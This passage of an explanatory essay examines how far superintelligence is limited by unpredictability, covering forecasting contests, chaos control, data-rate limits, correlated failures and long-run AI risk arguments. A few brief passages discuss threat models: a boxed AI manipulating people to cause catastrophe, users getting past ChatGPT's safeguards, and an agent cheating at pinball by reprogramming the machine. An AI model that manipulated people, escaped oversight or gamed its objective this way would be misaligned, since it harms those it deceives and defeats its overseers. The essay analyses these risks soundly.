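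Learning error could still have been large, because the data covered only a few thousand families, with a huge number of survey answers about each. Later studies make it less likely that this explains all of the failure. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) reports that predicting who will have a child remains hard even with official records on an entire population. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) describes a much broader test, with thousands of models for each of hundreds of life outcomes. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and the best models again did little better than an extremely simple one. Some kinds of outcome were easier to predict than others, but the pattern was weak.

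These limits apply to particular sets of data. A superintelligence that could read people's messages and bank statements might predict a layoff that no survey would reveal. It might also learn of an illness or a company's secret plans before the people affected did. Irreducible error would then be smaller, but decisions not yet made and accidents would still cause some.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. If each of 1,000 workers has an independent 10% chance of losing their job, nobody can say who will lose theirs, but the total will be between about 80 and 120 in 95% of cases. A recession makes the total harder to predict because it affects many workers at once. Wars and elections are also hard to predict when they depend on a few people's choices, especially if those people hear the forecast and respond to it.

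### A ceiling or a rising line

Matching human forecasters does not show whether AI has reached a ceiling. A system that improves from below human level to far above it must at some point score the same as one that has stopped at human level. The bots scored −1.25 and −0.26 in the last two FutureEval seasons, a difference well within the margin of error, so the results are consistent with both continued improvement and a ceiling.

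More seasons would help if the bots' lead over fresh teams of professionals either grew or stayed near zero. But measuring a small lead would take many more questions. As with repeated measurements, cutting the margin of error from six points to one would take about 36 times as many. To test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fairly, researchers would also need to analyze geopolitical questions separately and decide in advance how large a lead counts as meaningful.

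If AI systems forecast much better than people for a long time, that would show that people had not been close to the limit of what can be predicted. A plateau in the systems' accuracy would be harder to interpret. They might stop improving because world events are unpredictable, because they all read the same news and market prices, or because their developers had run out of good training methods.

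Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting accuracy has a ceiling, citing a 2010 study of prediction markets that he co-wrote. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for sports results, and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so sport is a bad guide to other events. In the sports data, the markets beat a forecaster who always said 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters beat the same 50% baseline by 0.13. Geopolitics is more predictable than sport, but these scores don't show how much forecasts of it could improve.

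Alexander guesses at the limit by analogy, using a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on Reeves's simple models, it would score 56. If it improved on them by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, says it improved on earlier superforecasters, it would score 65. These scores illustrate moderate further progress, but forecasting may not follow either pattern. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people.

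Some evidence suggests that today's systems are still below their limit. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that AI systems cannot always open web pages that people can read, and sometimes misapply probability. A year earlier, the same writer had thought that AI could not compete with the best people on political questions. AI systems have also made money on prediction markets, which is possible in the long run only if the market's probabilities can be improved. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But this return was atypical, among the best in Kalshi's history. Speed can also be as profitable as foresight, because a bot can search hundreds of small markets for obvious mistakes before anyone else corrects them.

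Researchers could measure the limit on forecasting accuracy directly in a simulated world. Lee and colleagues propose continuing the same saved game of Freeciv many times with different random numbers, although they have not yet done so. If one civilisation conquered another in 70 of 100 continuations, the right probability would be about 70%, and no forecaster could expect a Brier score better than 0.21. Researchers could then see how much of an AI system's error was avoidable. They would have to allow for facts in the saved game that were missing from the report given to the system, since even an ideal forecaster could not know those. This method would give the limit only for Freeciv, where simple programs control the civilisations. The limit for real politics could be quite different.

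## Steering what cannot be predicted

Even if human affairs can be forecast only poorly, what a forecaster can achieve may be less limited. A cyclist cannot say which way the front wheel will point in ten seconds, but can still ride to the shops. Feedback control means steering a system by measuring it repeatedly and correcting it each time, so each forecast only has to be accurate until the next correction.

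### From limited foresight to limited power

Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty builds up as a forecaster looks further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps. He compared this with machine tools, which no engineer can make infinitely precise, and concluded that the limit on prediction "places a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions". Kaj Sotala quotes the passage and replies to it in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016).

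Lawrence (2025), in *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, calls the promise of superintelligence as silly as that of perpetual motion, though a footnote narrows the target to a "superintelligence singularity". The second law of thermodynamics lets physicists rule out perpetual motion, and Lawrence is looking for a comparable law about intelligence. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* suggests one route, proving that the laws, data or computation behind a perfect prediction cannot be reduced to anything simpler. Lawrence asks whether such a proof would rule out an intelligence like Laplace's demon, and answers "I don't know". Even if it did, a superintelligence only has to be much better than people, and Lawrence has said that the limit is probably far above human ability.

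In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson similarly argue that intelligence brings diminishing returns in a chaotic system, because plans rely on predictions. Heninger (2023) goes further in the essay on pinball, claiming that players who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most children learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. Chess leaves plenty of room to improve on human play, and machines have beaten the best people since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it comes back. A machine could still outplay people, but only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

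AI Impacts also discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because beyond a certain point everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite evidence that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and that chief executives may need charisma more than extra intelligence. It also doubts that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

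### What good pinball players do

At the end of the pinball essay, Heninger mentions that professional players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers.

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks this refutes Heninger's essay, which calculated how soon a ball that nobody touches becomes unpredictable and then drew a conclusion about skill. Whether the limit was 12 bounces or 1,200 would not matter to a good player, who regains control of the ball long before then. Branwen says professionals can keep playing until they are too tired.

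Branwen adds that an agent doesn't need to understand what it can avoid. If one choice leads to chaos and another to a guaranteed reward, the best policy is to take the reward, and predicting the chaos would be wasted effort. An agent whose only goal is a high score could also cheat, for example by moving the ball with a magnet or reprogramming the machine.

A narrower version of Heninger's claim still holds. If the rules made players let the ball bounce a hundred times between the discs before it reached a chosen exit, intelligence would hardly help. Pinball designers seem to add chaos on purpose, since some ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times. Whether unpredictability limits an agent therefore depends on whether the agent can avoid the unpredictable part, and we can't tell from pinball whether it could do so when pursuing other goals.

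Another critic objected that the argument proves too much, because people live in the same chaotic world and have still reached the Moon. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, the argument needs the further premise that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. Nobody has shown this, and if it were true, human science would be almost finished.

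Sotala accepts that no AI could make a single plan that allows for every possibility, but human experts do not work from such plans either. A strong chess player cannot calculate a win from the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better to each position. An experienced firefighter often recognises the type of fire and knows at once what to do. Forecasters may not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once they had happened, questions such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden were much easier to forecast.

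Experts also correct their models as events unfold. One professor used inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He expected unemployment to rise from less than 1% to perhaps 10%, but it rose more slowly because the government closed factories less ruthlessly than it had said it would. The next model could include the government's caution. According to research that Sotala cites, people can handle only about three such factors at once in a mental simulation, whereas a computer model can have thousands.

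However, Sotala's evidence shows how much this kind of skill depends on feedback. A 1992 review found that weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become experts, but that stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts generally perform badly. An intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgment was right. A superintelligence could learn more from each result, but it would still have to wait for the results.

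### Keeping a pendulum and a plasma in place

An inverted pendulum is a rod that stands on a pivot with its weight at the top. If it tilts slightly, the tilt grows exponentially, as small errors do in a chaotic system. Engineers can keep it upright without predicting where it would otherwise fall.

One way is to shake the pivot rapidly up and down, an effect that the physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained in 1951. Averaged over each shake, the forces on the rod push it towards the line along which the pivot moves. For a pendulum of length *L*, the pivot's top speed has to exceed

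√(2*gL*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This is the speed that an object reaches after falling a distance *L*. For a one-metre pendulum, it is 4.4 metres a second, which takes about 14 shakes a second if the pivot moves 5 cm each way. The motor repeats the same movement whatever the pendulum does, so Kapitza's method uses no measurements and is not feedback. It makes the upright position stable, and errors then shrink instead of growing.

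Fusion researchers use feedback to keep a plasma in place. A tokamak, the most common kind of experimental fusion reactor, confines a plasma at tens of millions of degrees inside a ring of magnetic fields. A taller plasma performs better, but its position is unstable, and without correction it would hit the wall in a fraction of a second. Sensors measure the magnetic field around the plasma, and a computer adjusts the currents in the coils thousands of times a second. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled all 19 coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, updating them ten thousand times a second.

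The plasma inside a tokamak remains turbulent. The controller tries to keep coarse-grained quantities such as the plasma's position, shape and total current close to their targets, which doesn't require predicting individual swirls. But sudden losses of control are still a serious problem for fusion.

### Holding a chaotic system on a chosen path

In lectures in 1985, the physicist Freeman Dyson said that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. He was disagreeing with the mathematician John von Neumann, who had said in about 1950, "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong to imagine that small pushes in the right places could make any unstable motion stable. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, recount the disagreement and say that von Neumann's dream came true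 in 1990.

That year Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to do it. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, called periodic orbits, running through its motion. They are all unstable, so the system follows one for a while and then wanders off. The method holds it on one of them:

1. Record the system's behaviour, find some of the repeating paths and choose the most useful one.
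2. Measure how quickly the system leaves that path, and how the path shifts when someone slightly changes a setting, such as a voltage.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to the chosen path.
4. Change the setting by just enough to bring the system back to the path, or to a state from which it will approach the path by itself. Repeat this each time it starts to drift away.

Dubé and Després demonstrate the method on a rule like the one for the fish pond. If *x* is the density of fish this week, next week's density is

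3.8*x*(1 − *x*).

A density of 0.7368 would stay the same from week to week, but any small error grows by a factor of about 1.8 each week. Suppose the density is 0.0001 too high. If nobody intervenes, it will be 0.00018 too low the next week. If someone raises the 3.8 to 3.800929 for one week, perhaps by adding a little food, the density will be within 0.0000001 of the target.

In their simulation, Dubé and Després never changed this number by more than 0.1%. They held the density steady for 2,000 steps, then made it repeat in cycles of two, four, five and seven steps for the same length of time. They also simulated a ball on a chaotic billiard table whose shape they could adjust slightly, and made it repeat a pattern of nine bounces 5,000 times, for a total of 45,000 bounces. Nobody could predict a free ball for nearly that long. These simulations left out noise, which would make a real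 table harder to control.

Experimenters soon used the method to control a magnetic ribbon that moves chaotically, switching it between two orbits at will. They worked from recordings of its motion and did not need equations for it. Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can even be an advantage, because small changes can switch a chaotic machine between many kinds of behaviour, whereas they alter a stable machine's behaviour only slightly.

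The method can hold a system only on paths that already exist in its motion, and the controller has to wait for the system to come near the right one. In the example that Ott and colleagues tested, limiting the pushes to a tenth of the size makes the average wait about 15 times longer. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes slow convergence as a drawback of using such small pushes. Noise can also knock the system off the path, and it then wanders until it comes close again. In another of Dubé and Després's simulations, control failed soon after they switched to a simpler formula for the pushes, so a controller still needs a good short-term model of what its pushes will do.

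### The data-rate theorem

A controller has to receive information about an unstable system at least as fast as the system creates new uncertainty. Suppose a controller knows only that a pendulum's tilt is somewhere within a certain range. If errors grow at a rate λ, the range becomes *e*<sup>λ*t*</sup> times as wide after a time *t*. A sensor that sends *R* bits a second can divide the range into 2<sup>*Rt*</sup> equal parts in that time and report which part contains the true tilt. To keep the range from growing, 2<sup>*Rt*</sup> must be at least *e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>, so

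*R* ≥ λ / ln 2.

Control theorists call this the data-rate theorem, and two teams published general versions of it in 2004. No controller, however intelligent, can work with less information, and in practice controllers need somewhat more because of noise.

For an inverted pendulum, λ is √(*g*/*L*). If the pendulum is one metre long, λ is about 3.13 per second and the minimum data rate is about 4.5 bits a second. A video call uses hundreds of thousands of times as much.

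The theorem also shows why control is so much easier than prediction. If a system's errors kept growing at the pendulum's rate, forecasting it an hour ahead would take the same 4.5 bits for every second, or about 16,000 bits, all at the start. The forecaster would have to measure the initial state to nearly 4,900 decimal places. A controller can receive the same 16,000 bits over the hour, and none of its measurements has to be very precise. In Heninger's pinball game, where each bounce multiplies the error by five, a player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need only about 2.3 bits per bounce.

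If a system is unstable in several independent ways, the data rate needed to control it is the sum of the rates needed for each instability. This can make detailed control impossible. Steering every molecule in a litre of air would take around 10<sup>33</sup> bits a second, based on the collision estimates. But a gauge and a piston are enough to control only the pressure.

### Delay, speed and accuracy

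A controller always acts on slightly old information, and any error keeps growing during the delay. After a delay *d*, the error is *e*<sup>λ*d*</sup> times as large as it was when the sensor took its measurement. The table gives this factor for pendulums of three lengths.

| Length | Minimum data rate | Error growth in 0.1 seconds | Error growth in 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 14.3 bits a second | 2.7 times | 20,000 times |
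| 1 metre | 4.5 bits a second | 1.4 times | 23 times |
| 10 metres | 1.4 bits a second | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |

People take about 0.2 seconds to react. In that time, an error in balancing a one-metre stick nearly doubles, but with a 10 cm stick it grows sevenfold. This is why a broom is easier to balance on a fingertip than a pencil.

Distance can make the delay unavoidable. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel from the Moon to the Earth and back. If someone on Earth tried to balance a one-metre stick on the Moon, errors would grow about 26-fold during each round trip, even though the stick would fall more slowly in the Moon's weak gravity. Putting a simple controller on the Moon would be much easier.

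In 2021 Yorie Nakahira and colleagues studied how speed and accuracy trade off in human control. Volunteers played a driving game based on mountain biking, following a winding trail while bumps knocked them off course. The researchers delayed the steering or made it less precise, and measured how much worse people did.

A simple model shows why speed is so valuable. Suppose that random bumps can move a rider by up to one unit per step, that a correction takes *T* steps to work, and that the controller receives *R* bits per step. The largest error it can guarantee to avoid exceeding is

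*T* + 1/(2<sup>*R*</sup> − 1).

With a delay of one step and two bits per step, this is 1.33 units. With a delay of five steps and ten bits per step, it is just over 5. The slower controller does nearly four times worse, even though its measurements distinguish 256 times as many possibilities, because the rider can hit five bumps before the first correction takes effect.

Slow, accurate planning is still useful for whatever a rider can see coming. Nakahira and colleagues explain their results with two layers of control: a fast, inaccurate one that corrects for bumps and a slower, more accurate one that plans a route along the visible trail. The hierarchy Sandberg suggested for very large minds would divide the work similarly.

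### When a long forecast is worth having

The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen asked in 2021 how much decision-makers gain from long-range forecasts if they can change course later. In their model, a decision-maker tries to adapt to a changing environment, but every adjustment has a cost. They found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when adjustments are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

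For example, suppose a company wants its workforce to match demand. Being *d* workers away from the right number costs *d*² a year, and hiring or dismissing *c* workers in one year costs 10*c*². If future costs matter as much as present ones, the company should give the forecast for *m* years ahead a weight proportional to

0.73<sup>*m*</sup>.

The company should then give the forecast for ten years ahead only 4% as much weight as the figure for this year. It doesn't need to know demand that far ahead because it can adjust gradually as the time approaches. If changing the workforce were ten times as expensive, the company should give the ten-year forecast 37% as much weight as this year's figure.

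Long forecasts are most useful when a decision is expensive to change. A city can revise its snow-clearing plans every week, but it must choose the height of a sea wall before anyone knows how far the sea will rise over the next century. In reply to Heninger, Branwen cites Millner and Heyen's work to argue that agents with more control over events have less need for accurate long-range forecasts. A superintelligence that could rebuild the wall cheaply and quickly would have less need to know the sea level in advance.

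### Where feedback fails

Feedback cannot correct an irreversible mistake. A skydiver whose only parachute fails to open discovers the fault too late to fix it. Engineers avoid this problem by testing parachutes on dummies first, and by dividing a risky step into several that they can correct. A space probe, for example, adjusts its course several times on the way to a planet. Some actions cannot be tested safely beforehand or corrected afterward, so an agent has to rely on its forecast.

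A controller also has to keep observing and correcting the system. In the fish pond, if the corrections stopped when the density was within a ten-millionth of its target, the error would grow to about a tenth in 24 weeks. AI Impacts criticises stories in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends with factories that kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan absurd because no intelligence could predict the whole chain, though an AI that could watch each event and intervene again would not need to.

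The same applies to persuasion. AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain's neurons can make small errors grow within a second, so even an extremely accurate simulation of someone's brain would soon stop matching the real one. An AI could not test a long speech on the simulation and be sure how the person would respond. It is still unclear how much this chaos affects what people do. A human con artist manages without a simulation by watching the victim's face and changing the story when it isn't working, but can no longer do this if the victim walks away.

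Even a controller with perfect information may be too weak. A hand that can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared cannot stop a one-metre stick from falling once it leans more than about 12 degrees. If the hand also reacts a second late, the stick has to be within about half a degree of vertical when the sensor measures it. A weak controller can exploit chaos, in which a tiny push can eventually have a huge effect, only if it can predict that effect well enough to choose the right push. The weaker the push, the further ahead and the more precisely it has to predict. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but to keep control they would have to adjust their actions every day.

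Other agents may counteract an attempt to steer events. Someone who opens a window slightly to cool a room will have little effect if a thermostat turns up the heating. The thermostat is far less intelligent than the person, but it measures the temperature continually and cancels each small change. To cool the room, the person has to open the window wide enough to overpower the heating or switch the thermostat off. Markets, police forces and immune systems also correct disturbances, so a small action is less likely to grow into a large effect where they work well.

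Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. Researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors by reacting to people's moves instead of predicting them. A high-speed camera detects which shape a person's hand is starting to form, and the robot makes the winning shape within milliseconds. If the person chose by rolling a die and hid the choice until the robot had moved, both the robot and a superintelligence would win only a third of the time.

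## Whether a superintelligence could reliably foresee and manage risks

People have to guard in advance against disasters that feedback control cannot undo, but they can often do this without foreseeing the disaster itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers still cannot predict the day a weak bridge will fall, but they make bridges strong enough to carry far more than the expected load.

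Managing risk therefore includes tasks of very different difficulty. Predicting that a particular bridge will collapse next Tuesday would require detailed knowledge of its steel, its traffic and the weather. Estimating the chance that a bridge of that type will collapse this decade requires records of similar bridges. Building a bridge that stays up requires a safety margin wide enough to cover whatever the builder failed to predict. A superintelligence might therefore build excellent bridges even if it could not predict the day one would collapse.

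### One failure in a million

Suppose that an AI system makes a million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious failure. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.37,

so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. More generally, if the chance of failure per decision is a small number *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *N* decisions is about 1 − *e*<sup>−*Np*</sup>.

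| Chance of failure per decision | 100,000 decisions | 1 million decisions | 100 million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

A machine could be much more reliable than any person and still cause more failures, because it would make far more decisions. If a billion people each asked an AI system one question a day, it would answer 100 million questions in less than two and a half hours. Most mistakes would be harmless, so the table matters mainly for decisions that could do great damage.

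Testing rarely shows that a failure rate is this low. A self-driving car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that passes this test, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. To be 95% confident of that, the testers would need about three million miles without a failure. They would need 300 million to show, with the same confidence, that the car fails less than once in 100 million miles.

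Conditions can also change after the test. Once other drivers are used to self-driving cars, they might become more aggressive around them. OpenAI and outside experts examined ChatGPT's underlying technology for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

A constant risk of catastrophe, however small, will almost certainly lead to a catastrophe eventually, but a shrinking risk need not. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 this year and halves every year, the chance that one ever happens is less than 2 in 1,000. A superintelligence could therefore keep a civilisation safe for a very long time without reducing the risk to zero in any year, provided it kept finding and removing dangers faster than new ones appeared.

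### Backups that fail together

Redundancy can greatly reduce a risk. If two components each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. With three such components, all will fail together once in a billion uses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) to look for the same obstacles.

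Shared causes of failure weaken this protection. Thick fog can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time. Suppose 1% of each component's failures come from a cause that disables every component at once. Two components will then fail together about once in 91,000 uses, 11 times as often as if they were independent. A third component would hardly help, because the shared cause would still disable all three once in 100,000 uses.

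Copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistake when they face the same problem. In the extreme case, a million copies either all succeed or all fail. If each copy has a one in a million chance of failing, the chance of any failure is then also one in a million, compared with about 63% if the copies failed independently. The average number of failures is one in both cases. But when the copies fail together, a million things go wrong at once, and there may be no working system left to correct them.

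Reversible steps help in a different way, by giving someone time to undo a failure. If people or other systems catch and reverse 999 out of every 1,000 failures, the chance of an uncorrected failure in the original million decisions falls from 63% to 0.1%. But a checking system trained on the same data as the system it checks may have the same blind spots, and if it missed one failure in ten, the chance would be 9.5%.

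### Storms missing from the training data

A forecaster with an excellent record can still fail on something it has never encountered. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), using FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained one version on weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all the tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on a five-point scale.

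They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather as well as the full version, and predicted the storms' paths about as well, but it badly underestimated their strength. When it started from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres an hour in a day, it forecast a much weaker storm, and nothing in its output indicated an error. A third version, trained after the researchers removed the same number of moments from the data at random, did well, so the smaller amount of data alone did not explain the problem.

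FourCastNet could learn about strong storms in one ocean from those in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for the western Pacific only, the model still predicted that the Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, because they get their energy from a different process. The lack of a disaster in one region's training data was therefore less of a problem than the lack of that kind of disaster in all the training data.

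Newer results are more favourable to AI. An earlier global comparison found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues explain in *Beyond the record* (2026) that this could happen even if nothing were wrong with the models, because each was designed to give a single best forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to reach 36, 38 or 40 degrees. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38. Someone who checks such forecasts only on days that reach 40 will always find them two degrees too low.

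Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems that give a range of possible forecasts on temperatures and winds in 2022 that broke all local records for the same month since 1979. The AI systems forecast record heat and cold better than the leading physics-based system at almost every range from two to ten days. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer.

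In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast from the physics-based system, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, records occurred about 3% less often than WeatherNext 2's forecasts implied, but 48% more often than the physics-based forecasts implied.

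These results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model can have seen similar weather many times, whereas Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of storm from the training data. Strong cyclones are difficult even for models trained on them. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that Google's FGN model predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based system did, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. Storm paths depend mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

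A superintelligence might avoid FourCastNet's mistake by reasoning from the laws of physics, which also hold for record-breaking storms. It would have more trouble with dangers governed by laws nobody knows yet, such as the side effects of a new technology.

A superintelligence could also search for disasters that have not happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) simulated Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, with small changes to its starting conditions. The simulated storm turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes an AI model that starts from a disaster and generates a thousand 66-hour weather sequences that could have led to it, though some may be unrealistic. City planners could use such methods to prepare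 for a flood without knowing when it will come or which weather sequence will cause it.

### The odds of a catastrophe

Forecasters can show skill on short-range questions, but it is unclear how much this reveals about their estimates of rare catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a 2022 contest in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the contest's 172 questions were known.

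Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

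Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those methods did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Any short test of catastrophe forecasting has this weakness, because someone who always predicts no change will score well until a catastrophe happens.

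The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks such as human extinction. The results therefore don't help much in deciding whose estimates to believe, although 38 questions is a small sample and more answers will be known in 2030.

The same problem would affect a superintelligence. Suppose it puts the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and another forecaster puts it at 1%. Ten years without the catastrophe would be only 1.09 times as likely if the superintelligence were right as if the other forecaster were, and a century without it only about 2.5 times as likely. People would have to judge the estimate mainly by the reasoning behind it, or by looking at smaller accidents that happen more often.

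### When the calculation itself may be wrong

An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance is assuming that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong, and that the chance of such a flaw may be far greater than the calculated risk. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

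P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*),

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The expert has calculated only P(*X* | *A*).

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, about a hundred times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would hardly change the total risk.

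In 1954, an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo produced an explosion of 15 megatons, when its designers had expected about 6. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the bomb's lithium, would add almost nothing to the explosion. Doing the same calculation more precisely would not have corrected that assumption.

Ord and colleagues apply their method to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. They conclude that the risk was larger than the official estimates. A risk can be many times larger than a tiny estimate and still be very small, so this does not show that the collider was dangerous. The result also depends on P(*X* | not *A*), which is difficult to estimate because it applies when the best available argument has failed.

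A superintelligence could reduce the chance of a flaw in its reasoning by checking every step of the arithmetic, looking for assumptions that people had overlooked, and finding several separate arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if both rely on the same mistaken theory, the second adds little.

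### Machinery that maintains itself

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry, argues that advanced AI would be impossible to keep safe in the long run. Their argument concerns machinery that can learn, and that can maintain and replace all its own parts without people. It does not require the machinery to be hostile:

1. To replace its parts, the machinery has to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
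2. The parts affect their surroundings in countless ways, and some of these effects happen to help similar parts last longer or multiply.
3. Such parts become more common, much as natural selection makes some genes more common, whether or not anyone planned it.
4. Machines and people need different conditions. Making chips requires extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and machines can work without the air and water that people need.
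5. A control system can measure, model and correct only a small share of the machinery's effects, whereas selection acts on all of them.

Ellen and Landry conclude that conditions on Earth would drift until people could no longer survive, a process Ellen calls "substrate-needs convergence". Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Ellen uses the parasite *Toxoplasma* to show that greater intelligence is not always a defence. The parasite can make a rat lose its fear of cats without the rat knowing what is happening, even though the rat is far more intelligent. A cat then eats the rat and becomes the parasite's next host.

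One critic accepted that this pressure would exist but saw no reason why it must always be irresistible. The critic noted that people have resisted tempting uses of resources for many generations, as most Hindus in India do by not eating cows. Ellen replied that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, and that cows and people need much the same environment. The critic also suggested using many safeguards, so that harm would occur only if they all failed at once. Ellen answered that redundancy works for aircraft because their designers know what they must keep safe, while a learning machine would keep changing in ways that its original safeguards did not cover.

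Selection also requires copies that differ, and computers can copy code with almost no errors. Such accurate copying would slow the process that Ellen and Landry describe, or might stop it for some parts of the system. Ellen replies that learning would keep changing the code, and that nobody can make perfect copies of hardware.

The fifth step is the weakest. A controller does not have to track every effect to prevent the dangerous ones, just as a gauge and a piston can control a gas's pressure without tracking its molecules. To keep people alive, the controller would have to keep temperature, oxygen, poisons and other conditions within certain limits despite any disturbance. Ellen believes there are too many such conditions to control, but argues this only in words, without a proof.

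The history of chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, partly supports both sides. Manufacturers began selling them in the 1930s, and nobody was checking whether they damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Chemists first warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict the gases, soon enough that the ozone layer has begun to recover.

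Ellen and Landry have therefore not shown that disaster is inevitable. They do identify a risk that even a well-intentioned superintelligence could miss, because the danger would come from many small changes rather than from anyone's plan. Their argument also applies only to machinery that no longer needs people. As long as people run the factories and can refuse to make new parts, they have a way to stop the process.

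### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it. They call this approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

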